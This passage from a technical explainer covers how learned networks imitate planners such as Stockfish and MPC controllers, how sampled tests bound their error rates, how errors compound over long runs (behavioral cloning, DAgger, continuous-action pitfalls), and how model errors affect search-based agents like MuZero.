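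The gap also depends on how much planning the reference planner does. Stockfish reached 2935 in the same tournament when it could divide 1.5 seconds per position freely among the moves, instead of spending 50 milliseconds on each. The labels therefore came from a weaker version of Stockfish than was possible in about the same total time. For a different chess system, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports 1,658 Elo for the network's moves alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, so the gap would keep growing with more search.

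Ruoss and colleagues also measured action agreement and rank correlation in smaller experiments, using the 9M design and training data from one million games.

| What the network learned to predict | Action agreement | Kendall's τ | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% |
| State values | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% |
| Best action | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% |

A network that disagrees with Stockfish on 37% of moves can solve five puzzles out of six. The rank correlation is low, but it covers every pair of legal moves, which makes 435 pairs in a typical position with about 30 moves, and most of these probably don't affect play. The top and bottom rows differ by only six points in agreement but by almost 18 in puzzle accuracy. When all three networks had the same number of training examples, the action-value network no longer played better than the state-value network,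 and the best-action network remained about 250 Elo points behind both.

The choice of training states mattered more than the choice of target. Ruoss and colleagues trained on data without duplicate positions. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings appeared many times, agreement fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. The test set also had no duplicates, which favors the network trained without them. When the 9M network played Chess960, its Lichess rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

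### Won games that the network fails to win

The ChessBench networks sometimes fail to finish a game they have already won, even though their scores match the labels. Stockfish normally reports an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues converted to a chance of winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead, and they recorded all of these cases as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five have the same label. The network also sorts its predictions into 128 equal bins, so an advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into the same top bin as a forced mate.

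In one game against a human, the 9M network could have forced mate in three with a knight move, but it played a different knight move that forced mate in five. That would still have won, but the network keeps no plan from one turn to the next and may switch to a different one. This can continue for many moves, each scored near 100%, until the game is drawn or the network makes a real mistake.

None of these moves has any regret under the planner's labels, because the labels don't show whether the player is getting closer to mate. In the grid, discounting prevents this problem by making cells nearer the goal worth more. With γ = 1 and no slipping, every cell would be worth 10, and a robot could walk back and forth forever without incurring any regret. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with two states that are each one step from the goal.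 The goal can still be reached after moving from one to the other, so a policy can choose an acceptable action every time and never get there.

The agent needed help turning won positions into wins, and Ruoss and colleagues solved this by bringing back the planner, Stockfish. If the network scores all of its top five moves above 99%, Stockfish checks them, and if its scores agree, the agent plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest. The agent therefore uses search in won positions.

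The network also fails because its input includes only the current position. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so a move that wins the first time a position occurs may draw the third time. The network must give the move the same score both times because the inputs are identical. The agent therefore checks whether its next move would make a position occur for the third time and, if so, sets that move's score to 50%. It still can't anticipate a repetition several moves ahead.

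### What a sample of tests can guarantee

All of these figures come from samples. Work on *model predictive control* (MPC) shows most clearly how far a sample supports a guarantee. An MPC controller solves an optimisation over the next several steps, applies the first action and repeats. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) replaced such a controller with a network in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They first designed the MPC with a safety margin, so that the system stays stable and within its limits even if every action is off by up to a tolerance η. If the network's action is always within η of the MPC's, the same guarantee holds for the network.

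They couldn't show this for every state, so they tested it on complete runs:

1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Let the network control a simulation until the system is close to its target, where a simple controller with its own guarantee can take over.
3. Compare the network's action with the MPC's in every state along the way.
4. Pass the run only if the difference never exceeds η.

The statistics require independence, which holds between runs from independently drawn starting states but not between successive decisions in a run. The procedure also tests the network on the states that its own decisions lead to.

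*Hoeffding's inequality* then limits how far the pass rate in the sample, μ̃, is likely to be from the true pass rate, μ. For p runs,

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01, which gives ε = √(ln 200 / 2p). Hertneck and colleagues ran 34,980 simulations of a chemical reactor, and 99.87% of them passed. The formula gives ε = 0.87 percentage points, so the true pass rate is at least about 99%. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner. The whole procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on an ordinary computer.

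About 45 runs failed, meaning their error exceeded η. The guarantee no longer applies to those runs, but the reactor may still have stayed within its limits.

The guarantee holds for starting states drawn evenly from the permitted region, so a reactor that usually starts in one corner could have a much lower pass rate. It also assumes that the simulation is accurate. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) describes a version of the guarantee for a real robot arm, with part of the error margin reserved for differences between the model and the arm. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds more runs if the network doesn't pass at first, and retrains the network if it still doesn't. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the real confidence is lower than stated unless the calculation corrects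 for this.

Proofs can remove the need to rely on a sample. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives design conditions that guarantee safety and stability before the network is deployed.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a needlessly loose bound when failures are rare, because it doesn't use their rarity. An exact calculation for 45 failures in 34,980 runs would give a pass rate of at least about 99.8%, again if the number of runs was fixed in advance. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if n tests produce no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits to a 1983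 paper by the statistician Hanley.

Suppose that a surrogate matches its planner in 10,000 independent tests without an error. The upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03% per decision. (Hoeffding's inequality would give about 1.4%.) At that rate, the chance of at least one error in a run of 1,000 independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A perfect score on 10,000 test decisions is still compatible with an error in about a quarter of all 1,000-decision runs. The engineer would need about 300,000 error-free decisions to lower that figure to 1%. Testing 300 complete runs without an error uses the same number of decisions and gives the same bound, without assuming that the decisions within a run are independent.

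The 26% is an upper bound on the share of runs with an error rather than a forecast of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in further calculations. They recommend a Bayesian estimate that includes whatever else is known about the risk. If we assume beforehand that all error rates are equally likely, 10,000 clean tests imply an error in about 9% of runs. Another common neutral assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 5%. Winkler and colleagues point out that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting results.

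These calculations don't help if the tests come from the wrong states. Suppose the warehouse has 100,000 cells and the surrogate makes a fatal error only at the doorway. A random sample of 10,000 cells has a 90% chance of missing the doorway, in which case the surrogate gets a perfect score. The 0.03% bound is correct for cells chosen at random, but every run passes through the doorway and so ends in the shaft.

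### Searching for bad decisions

Random sampling finds rare errors slowly, so researchers in AI planning have borrowed methods from software testing that search for them deliberately. *Fuzzing* generates unusual test cases by randomly changing existing ones. A *test oracle* checks whether the result of a test is wrong.

A policy may fail a run because the situation was already hopeless. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore define a *bug* as a state from which some other policy would have done better. The size of the bug is |V^π(s) − V\*(s)|, the policy's regret in that state relative to the best possible policy. The definition doesn't assume that the policy imitates a planner, so it also covers policies learned by trial and error.

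Confirming a bug means showing that a better policy exists. That is itself a planning problem, and people train policies mainly where planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that the optimistic estimates planners already use can't confirm a bug on their own. If a policy takes 12 steps and an estimate shows that the goal is at least 8 steps away, a shorter plan may exist, but confirming the bug requires finding one. One of their oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and then follows the policy. If this reaches the goal at a lower cost, or reaches it when the policy alone does not, the state is a bug. This oracle has no false positives, but it misses bugs that take more than two changed actions to avoid.

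To find states worth checking, they started from each problem's initial state and took random walks of up to five steps, collecting as many as 200 states. In the guided version, the walks favored actions after which the policy needed more steps to reach the goal. They tested neural policies on problems from planning competitions, using only those each policy could already solve from the initial state.

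| Type of problem | Problems solved | Avoidable failures, unguided walks | Avoidable failures, guided walks | Solved states with a cheaper plan, guided walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Scanalyzer policy solves all the standard problems, but a few steps away from their initial states it often fails to reach a goal that another policy could reach. The Gripper policy always reaches the goal but nearly always does so inefficiently, so whether it has many bugs depends on whether efficiency matters. In Spanner, where a wrong move can make the goal unreachable, the policy failed from almost all of the collected states, about 140 out of 143 on average. No policy could have succeeded from those states, so none of the failures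 was a bug, and simply counting failures would have been misleading.

These percentages are not error rates in normal use, because the walks take the agent to states that the policy might never reach by itself, and the guided walks are designed to find difficult states. The searches took hours rather than seconds, partly because these networks are slow to run.

Checking for safety can be much faster than checking for the lowest cost. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to problems in which an action can have several outcomes. A state is safe if some policy avoids danger from there whatever the outcomes. A safe state is a bug if the tested policy can still lead from it to danger.

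Jain and colleagues also look for the *fault*, the decision that takes the agent from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. Bugs alone don't identify this decision. If a car accelerates toward a wall, every earlier state in the run is a bug, including the one where it turned 27 steps before. To find the fault, they generate a dangerous run by choosing outcomes that bring the agent closer to danger, then work backwards through it and check whether each state was safe.

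Their best algorithm settled almost every state in a fraction of a second, partly because a safe alternative only has to avoid danger, not reach the goal, so driving in circles is enough. The algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the dangerous runs, and exactly one in nearly all of these. A run without an identified fault may have started in a state where nothing could guarantee safety, or the search may have run out of time or memory.

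A narrower search, limited to alternatives that differ from the policy in only one or two decisions per run, found far fewer bugs and was no faster at confirming them. But when it succeeds by changing one decision, the engineer learns that a small correction would have been enough.

Choosing the outcomes deliberately exposed many more dangerous runs than choosing them at random. In Blocksworld, none of the fuzzing methods found dangerous runs. The rule of three doesn't give a bound on how often dangerous runs occur there, because the search chooses outcomes deliberately and the model doesn't assign them probabilities.

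## How small errors add up over many steps

Tests can measure how often a surrogate's outputs differ from its planner's, and by how much. The resulting loss in performance also depends on how many steps the agent takes and whether it can recover from a wrong one.

### From wrong values to wrong actions

Small errors in value often cause no regret, because the surrogate still picks the best action wherever the action gap is more than twice its largest error, ε. In the grid, the smallest action gap is 0.22, between "up" and "down" at the start. A surrogate whose action-values are all within 0.1 of the true values therefore reproduces the whole decision table and has no regret, however long it acts.

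Many problems have much smaller gaps. A controller that acts a hundred times a second can correct a poor action a hundredth of a second later, so its best and second-best actions have almost the same value. With gaps this small, errors change many choices. Each wrong choice loses at most 2ε of value, but the agent may lose that much at every step.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how large the total can get. Suppose that a network's state values are all within ε of the best achievable values, and that the agent has an exact model of the environment. At each step it takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted predicted value, which is called acting *greedily*. Its regret in any state is then at most

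2γε / (1 − γ)

To see why, let L be the largest regret in any state, and consider the state where it occurs. The values of the next states are discounted by γ, and the agent's estimate of each can be off by up to ε, so its action is at most 2γε worse than the best one if it acts perfectly from then on. But the agent keeps acting greedily, so it can lose up to L more from the next state, which is γL after discounting. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

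The factor in front of ε is 18 at γ = 0.9, 198 at γ = 0.99 and 1,998 at γ = 0.999. For a network that predicts action-values, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99. This bound is slightly larger because the agent compares the predicted action-values directly, so their errors are not discounted by a step.

A simple case comes very close to the bound. A robot in a hall can move into a side room for a reward of 0, after which nothing more happens, or wait in the hall for a reward of −0.197 per step. The true value of both places is 0, but the network estimates +0.1 for the hall and −0.1 for the room. With γ = 0.99, waiting scores −0.197 + 0.099 = −0.098 and leaving scores −0.099, so the robot waits. The comparison is the same at every step, so it waits forever. Its total discounted loss is 0.197/(1 − 0.99) = 19.7, which is 197 times the error of 0.1 in each of the network's estimates.

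The loss is usually far smaller than the bound, because reaching the bound would require errors that favor the wrong action by the maximum amount at every step. In the grid, errors of 0.13 in two state values sent the robot down instead of up. The bound allows a regret of 2.34 in that case, but the actual regret is 0.22 because the robot makes the mistake only once.

Engineers can't calculate the bound directly, since ε depends on the best achievable values, which they don't know. But they can compare the network's value for a state with the value they get by looking one step ahead and using the network's values there. If the two never differ by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound gives 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.99 is 19,800 times δ. Even if δ is 0.001, the bound only guarantees a regret of at most 19.8, and engineers have to show that the two values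 differ by no more than 0.001 in every state.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can still mean failure at the task. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 10 that is 40 moves away has a value of only 0.16, so a robot that never reaches it can still satisfy a guarantee that regret is below 0.2.

### An exact formula for regret

The greedy bound depends on the largest error anywhere, including in states that the agent never reaches. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula that uses only the states the agent does reach. It is now known as the *performance difference lemma*. For a planner and its surrogate, it reads

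V_plan(s₀) − V_net(s₀) = E_net [ Σₜ γᵗ (V_plan(sₜ) − Q_plan(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where E_net is the average over runs in which the surrogate acts. Each term is the cost of one of the surrogate's actions if the planner took over immediately afterwards. The regret is the discounted sum of these costs along the surrogate's own run.

Suppose the surrogate makes the first t moves of a run and the planner makes the rest. At t = 0 the expected return is the planner's, and as t grows it approaches the surrogate's. Each additional move by the surrogate changes the expected return by one term of the sum.

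The surrogate that pushes against the crate forever loses 0.73 with each push, the difference between the action-values of "up" and "right". The push leaves the robot in the same state, so the loss repeats at every step. The discounted sum is 0.73/(1 − 0.9) = 7.3, which is the entire value of the task, apart from rounding.

The formula uses the planner's values in the states the surrogate visits. It also works with the surrogate's values in the states the planner visits, but finding those values requires knowing what happens when the surrogate acts. A recording of the planner's runs doesn't contain either set of values.

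Kakade and Langford used the formula to study how a policy can have little room for improvement in the states it usually visits and still be far from optimal, because the best policy visits other states. They bounded the policy's shortfall using the largest ratio, across states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often that state appears in training.

By the same reasoning, regret is at most the average loss per decision on the test states, times the number of steps in a run, times the largest ratio of how often the surrogate visits a state to how often the test includes it. In the warehouse example, the doorway next to the lift shaft is one of 100 cells and the tenth cell of every ten-step run. If the loss from the fall is C, the average loss in a test of every cell is C/100. The doorway makes up 1% of the test but 10% of the run, a ratio of 10, so the upper limit is 10 ×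 10 × C/100 = C, which is the true regret. If the test leaves out the doorway, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no upper limit on regret.

### Learning only from the planner's runs

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to copy a planner, training only on states from the planner's own runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the regret of behavioral cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps.

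Suppose that a run has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the surrogate disagrees with the planner on a fraction ε of the decisions in the planner's runs. Until its first disagreement, the surrogate goes through the same states as the planner. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and a run that contains one can cost at most T more than the planner's. The expected regret is therefore at most

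T · Tε = T²ε

No better bound holds in general, because the disagreements may all occur on the first move, with probability Tε, and a wrong first move may spoil every later step.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, which only means that every step could be bad. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the expected number of bad steps depends on what happens after an error.

| After a wrong action, the agent | Expected number of bad steps in 100 |
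|---|---|
| never recovers | 37 |
| stays off course until another error happens to put it right | 29 |
| recovers after five bad steps | about 5 |
| recovers at once | 1 |

If the agent never recovers from an error, step t is bad unless the first t decisions were all correct. The expected number of bad steps is therefore the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the 100 steps, or 37.2. The figure of 29 comes from Kääriäinen's formula for sequence prediction, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reproduces. In that setting, each prediction builds on the one before, so an error makes the following predictions wrong until a second error flips them back to correct.

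The quadratic growth is easiest to see at lower error rates. At 0.1%, an agent that never recovers averages 4.9 bad steps in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. An agent that recovers at once goes from 0.1 to 0.2. To average one bad step in a run of 100, the agent that never recovers needs an error rate of about 0.02%, compared with 1% for the agent that recovers at once.

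### Training on the surrogate's own mistakes

A cloned policy often fails to recover because it has never seen a recovery. A planner that always drives down the center of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the edge. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for *dataset aggregation*), which the Hex experiments also used, to collect those examples:

1. Run the planner, record its states and actions, and train a first network on them.
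2. Let the network act, and have the planner label every state that the network reaches with the action it would have taken there.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new network on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the network that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the planner can make some of the moves itself, because a poor first network may otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

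The benefit follows from the performance difference lemma. Let ε now be the surrogate's error rate in the states that it reaches itself, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the planner takes over afterwards. In each of the T steps, the surrogate makes an error with probability ε on average and loses at most u, so its regret is at most

uTε

*Recoverability* means that u stays small however long the run is. If the planner can correct any mistake at a cost of 1, then u = 1, and the example with 100 steps and a 1% error rate gives an expected cost of at most 1. If a wrong move can drop the robot into a lift shaft, u is close to T and the bound is again T²ε. Recoverability depends on the planner and the environment, so training the network doesn't change it, although DAgger can teach the network the recoveries that its planner knows.

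The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a network with a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Each network determines which states the next batch of data contains, so the training problem keeps changing. Ross and colleagues treat this as a problem in online learning, where a learner makes each of a series of choices before seeing its result. They show that, over enough rounds, the networks' average loss comes close to that of the best single network for all the collected data. At least one network in the series must therefore do about as well in the states it reaches itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

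The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single minimum, but a deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The bound is also useful only if a single network can match the planner in all the collected states, including the unusual ones that earlier networks reached through their own errors. A small network may be accurate in the states the planner usually visits but lack the capacity to match it in the rest.

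Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A human player supplied the correct actions for the racing game Super Tux Kart, and a near-optimal planner supplied them for Super Mario Bros. DAgger outperformed the earlier methods on both. DAgger suits planners particularly well because a planner can label any state at any time, whereas a person has to judge the right action in situations that the learned policy got into. However, it requires more planning during training, which may be considerable if each label takes a second of search.

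### When longer runs do no harm

The quadratic bound limits the regret for a given error rate, but the error rate may depend on the length of the runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning sometimes needs no more recorded runs for a long task than for a short one.

They analyzed cloning with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the planner's action. Added up over a run, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the planner's entire sequence of actions, so training with it favors networks that reproduce complete runs.

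The reasoning is simplest when the planner always takes the same action in the same state and training chooses from N candidate networks, one of which copies the planner exactly. Consider a candidate that departs from the planner at some point in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it matches all of n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. So with confidence 1 − δ, every candidate that matches them all has a p of at most about

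log(N/δ) / n

If the network never departs from the planner during a run, it earns the same reward as the planner. Otherwise it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. Its regret is therefore at most about R · log(N/δ)/n, which has no separate term for the number of steps. With a million candidates (N), 1,000 recorded runs (n) and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the network departs from the planner in at most about 1.8% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

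This is consistent with the quadratic bound. With a 1% error rate per decision, 63% of 100-step runs contain a departure, and reducing that to 1.8% requires an error rate of about 0.02%. Longer runs require a lower rate, but each recorded run also contains more decisions to learn from, and under these assumptions the two effects cancel out.

This result depends on three assumptions. First, one of the available networks has to match the planner exactly (*realizability*). Second, the same network has to act at every step. A separate network for each step would get only one example per run, and regret would again depend on the horizon. Third, R has to stay fixed. If every step can add a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps and regret grows linearly. For planners that choose at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable in this last case unless something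 like recoverability holds.

They also prove that, without further assumptions about the available networks, interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on cloning with the log loss. They still think DAgger probably helps in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, regret stayed about the same or fell slightly as the runs got longer.

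### When errors grow exponentially

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a much worse result for systems such as robots, where an action is a quantity like a force. In some problems, the surrogate's error when it acts exceeds the error achievable on the planner's own runs by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the planner is smooth and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out quickly both when the planner acts and when nobody does.

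A surrogate can destabilise a stable system through its own reactions. Suppose that x is a robot's distance from its path and u is the steering action, with

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ

Without steering, any deviation x from the path halves at each step. The planner stays exactly on the path, so every recorded example has x = 0 and a steering input of u = 0. A network that learns u = 0.7x fits these examples perfectly. But when the network steers, a deviation of x becomes 0.5x + 0.7x = 1.2x at the next step. After 100 steps, a deviation of one millionth grows to about 83.

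In this example a cautious network could output u = 0 everywhere and be safe. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems where doing this would keep the system stable but fail to match the planner on the recorded runs. There are two possible systems, each with its own planner, and each planner would destabilise the other system. You can't tell from the recorded runs which system is the real one. Any smooth surrogate that matches the planner on those runs destabilises at least one of the two systems.

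The result holds for every method that learns only from recorded runs and produces a smooth policy that reacts to the current state and either is deterministic or adds the same random noise everywhere. It doesn't hold if the planner's runs are spread out enough to show how the planner responds to deviations, or if the learner knows how the system behaves, although methods that use this knowledge may be slow. If the system can be unstable, every method that relies on recordings alone has some cases where errors grow exponentially.

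More complicated policies can also avoid this buildup of errors. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning with a squared loss accumulated large errors. A *diffusion policy*, which generates its action from random noise over several rounds, did better. Its errors fell further when it committed to *chunks* of four or eight actions at a time. The policy doesn't react to deviations during a chunk, so the system's own stability can shrink them. Random steering and no steering both gave larger errors at first, but these errors didn't build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

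These findings are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues, because the two papers measure error differently. Foster and colleagues count the runs in which the network departs from the planner at all. This measure is sensible in chess, where a network can play exactly the planner's move for many turns. But a network that outputs a force will almost never match the planner's force exactly, so it departs from the planner at the first step of every run. The fraction p is then 1, and the bound shows only that the network can lose everything. Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the size of the deviation, which can be tiny at first and then grow.

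Their result describes the worst case, so errors don't have to explode in every system with continuous actions. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its regret didn't grow with the horizon. An engineer who copies a planning controller is also usually better off than the learner in this theorem, because the controller contains a model of the system and can label any state the engineer chooses, including states far from the path.

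### Copying a planner that sees more

More data or a better choice of states can't remove every copying error. Developers often run the planner in a simulator, where it has access to the exact state, and then train a network to copy it from only camera images or noisy sensor readings. Two situations may give the network identical inputs even though the planner acts differently in them.

Suppose a reward of 10 is behind one of two doors, and a sign around the corner shows which one. Reading the sign reduces the return by 1. A planner that sees through the doors goes straight to the reward and gets 10. A network trained to copy the planner sees two identical doors, picks the right one half the time and gets 5 on average. The best policy for an agent that can't see through doors is to read the sign first, for a return of 9. Only 1 of the network's 5 points of regret is due to its poorer view.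 The other 4 come from copying a planner that never needs to read the sign, so the network won't learn to read it from any number of recorded runs. DAgger doesn't help either, because the planner labels every state with the direct route.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied a milder version of the problem, in which observations usually reveal the state. Each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and can otherwise be misleading. How much a copy loses depends on whether the environment behaves randomly.

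If each action has a fixed result, observations accumulate. An agent that has worked out where it is can keep track of its position from its own actions, and each new observation makes it more certain. Almost all the confusion occurs in the first few steps, and the best possible copy loses at most a constant times δ, however long the run. If the network can see only its last L observations, the bound has an additional term,

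2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. With δ = 1%, every two extra observations shrink this term by a factor of 12.5.

If the environment is random, old observations can stop being useful. In the extreme case, the state is reshuffled at every step, so only the current observation matters, and it misleads the copy with probability up to δ. Song and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, the difference between the copy's runs and the planner's grows in proportion to δH, until the two have almost nothing in common. Neither a longer memory nor more training data reduces this difference. With δ = 1% and 100 steps, a copy that goes wrong whenever its observation is misleading departs from the planner in up to 63% of runs.

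Reinforcement learning can do better here because the agent learns by trial and error, trying to find the best action given its own observations. It doesn't have to predict what a planner with more information would do.

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated walking and running tasks. A policy trained with access to the exact state acted as the planner, and the networks that copied it saw a short sequence of recent observations. When the simulated motors were exact, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and reached them faster than reinforcement learning. Plain cloning was competitive on the easiest task but fell behind on the two harder ones. When they added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels. Providing more past observations didn't help the copying networks but sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

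Song and colleagues also varied the length of the runs from 50 to 450 steps, scaling rewards to keep the total comparable. Cloning's regret rose strongly with length, and DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such effect on similar tasks, but their networks received all the information that the planner had. Song and colleagues suggest that errors build up over long runs mainly when no available network can match the planner, and less because of a shortage of data. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it rests on comparing two papers with different setups.

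Changing the planner so that it acts similarly in similar states can reduce the error, because the network then loses less by mistaking one state for another. Song and colleagues encouraged this by training the better-informed policy with extra motor noise, which rewards actions that still work when the movement is slightly off. When they made copies for an environment with a noise level of 0.2, some policies trained with more noise produced better copies than the policy trained at 0.2. The margin was wide on the humanoid walking task and small on the dog walking task. The advantage disappeared when the real environment had no noise.

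## When search relies on a learned model or evaluator

Many agents still search explicitly but use a learned model, a learned evaluator or both, so their choice of action depends on estimates that may be wrong.

### From model errors to value errors

The *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a policy's value can be when the agent calculates it in an inaccurate model. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In a common modern version, the model's expected rewards are off by at most ε_r. Its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_p in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If real values lie within a range of width W, then for every policy π and state s

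|V̂^π(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ (ε_r + γ ε_p W / 2) / (1 − γ)

where V̂ is the value in the model. The numerator is the most that a single step can add to the error. The factor of ½ is there because any probability that the model wrongly takes from one state must go to another, so the L1 norm counts it twice. The same error can recur at every later step, and discounting limits the total to 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one step.

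Suppose the model of the grid leaves out the 1% chance of slipping. For a move that starts in the bottom row, it predicts a 100% chance of reaching the intended cell instead of 99%, and a 0% chance of falling instead of 1%, so ε_p is 0.02. For the final move into the goal, it predicts a reward of 10, but the real expected reward is 9.9, so ε_r is 0.1. With values between 0 and 10, the bound is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 10/2)/0.1 = 1.9. The actual error for the bottom route is 7.29 − 7.07 = 0.22. The bound is much larger because it allows for an error at every step forever, and this route has only three slippery moves.

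Small model errors do more damage over long horizons. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the model omits a 1% chance per step of a breakdown that ends the run. The model predicts a value of 100, but the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3. The lemma bounds the error at 99, which is of little use because values must lie between 0 and 100.

If the model's estimate of every policy's value is within B of its true value, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2B worse than the policy that is actually best. The reasoning is the same as for a surrogate's scores.

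The lemma uses the largest error anywhere, even in places the agent will never visit. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) gives a bound that counts only errors in places the plan visits. The robot in the paper has to predict what its camera will show in places it hasn't reached. The accurate network for this is too slow to use while planning, so a faster one replaces it. The error in a plan's value is at most a sum over the plan's steps. Each step's term is the average L1 distance between the two networks' predictions at the places the plan visits, multiplied by the largest total reward still available.

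They calculate the distances beforehand at a sample of places, so the planner never has to run the slow network. A route through visually complicated surroundings gets a looser bound than one past blank walls. The guarantee covers only the difference between the two networks. It doesn't cover how much either network differs from the real camera, and it assumes the model of the robot's movement is correct.

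### Models that are right only about value

A model can also be wrong about many things that make no difference to the agent's reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a model by whether it gives the right values. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which calculates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

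T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here v is any function that assigns a value to each state, and the average is over the outcomes of following policy π. A model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if its updates match the real environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, but the model always predicts red. Before going in, the agent must pick one of two keys. The silver key opens a box worth 10 in either room. The gold key opens a box worth 12 in the red room and nothing in the blue one.

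| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the silver key | 10 | 10 |
| Take the gold key | 6 | 12 |

The model predicts the wrong room half the time, yet it is exactly right about the silver key. An engineer who tested it only on an agent that always takes the silver key would find no error in its values, but a planner that uses the model takes the gold key and loses 4.

Exact equivalence is too much to expect from a trained network. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, therefore allow the model's updates over k steps to be off by up to ε in the maximum norm, which is the largest error in any state. If this holds when the updates start from the policies' own true values, the model's values for those policies are off by at most

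ε / (1 − γᵏ)

With k = 1, this has the same form as the simulation lemma, but ε now counts only the errors that affect value. To limit the regret of planning, the tolerance has to hold for all policies, including ones the agent has never tried. In the example, ε is 0 for the silver key and 6 for the gold one.

A small model may have to be either accurate for a few value functions or roughly right for many. Grimm and colleagues found cases where an agent with a small network did better with the first kind of model.

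### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes it with three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first, h, turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value. MuZero's search uses much the same rule as AlphaZero's but moves between hidden states, so it doesn't need a game simulator to look ahead. In the Atari game Alien, MuZero scored about 713,000 points, compared with 6,400 for a human player.

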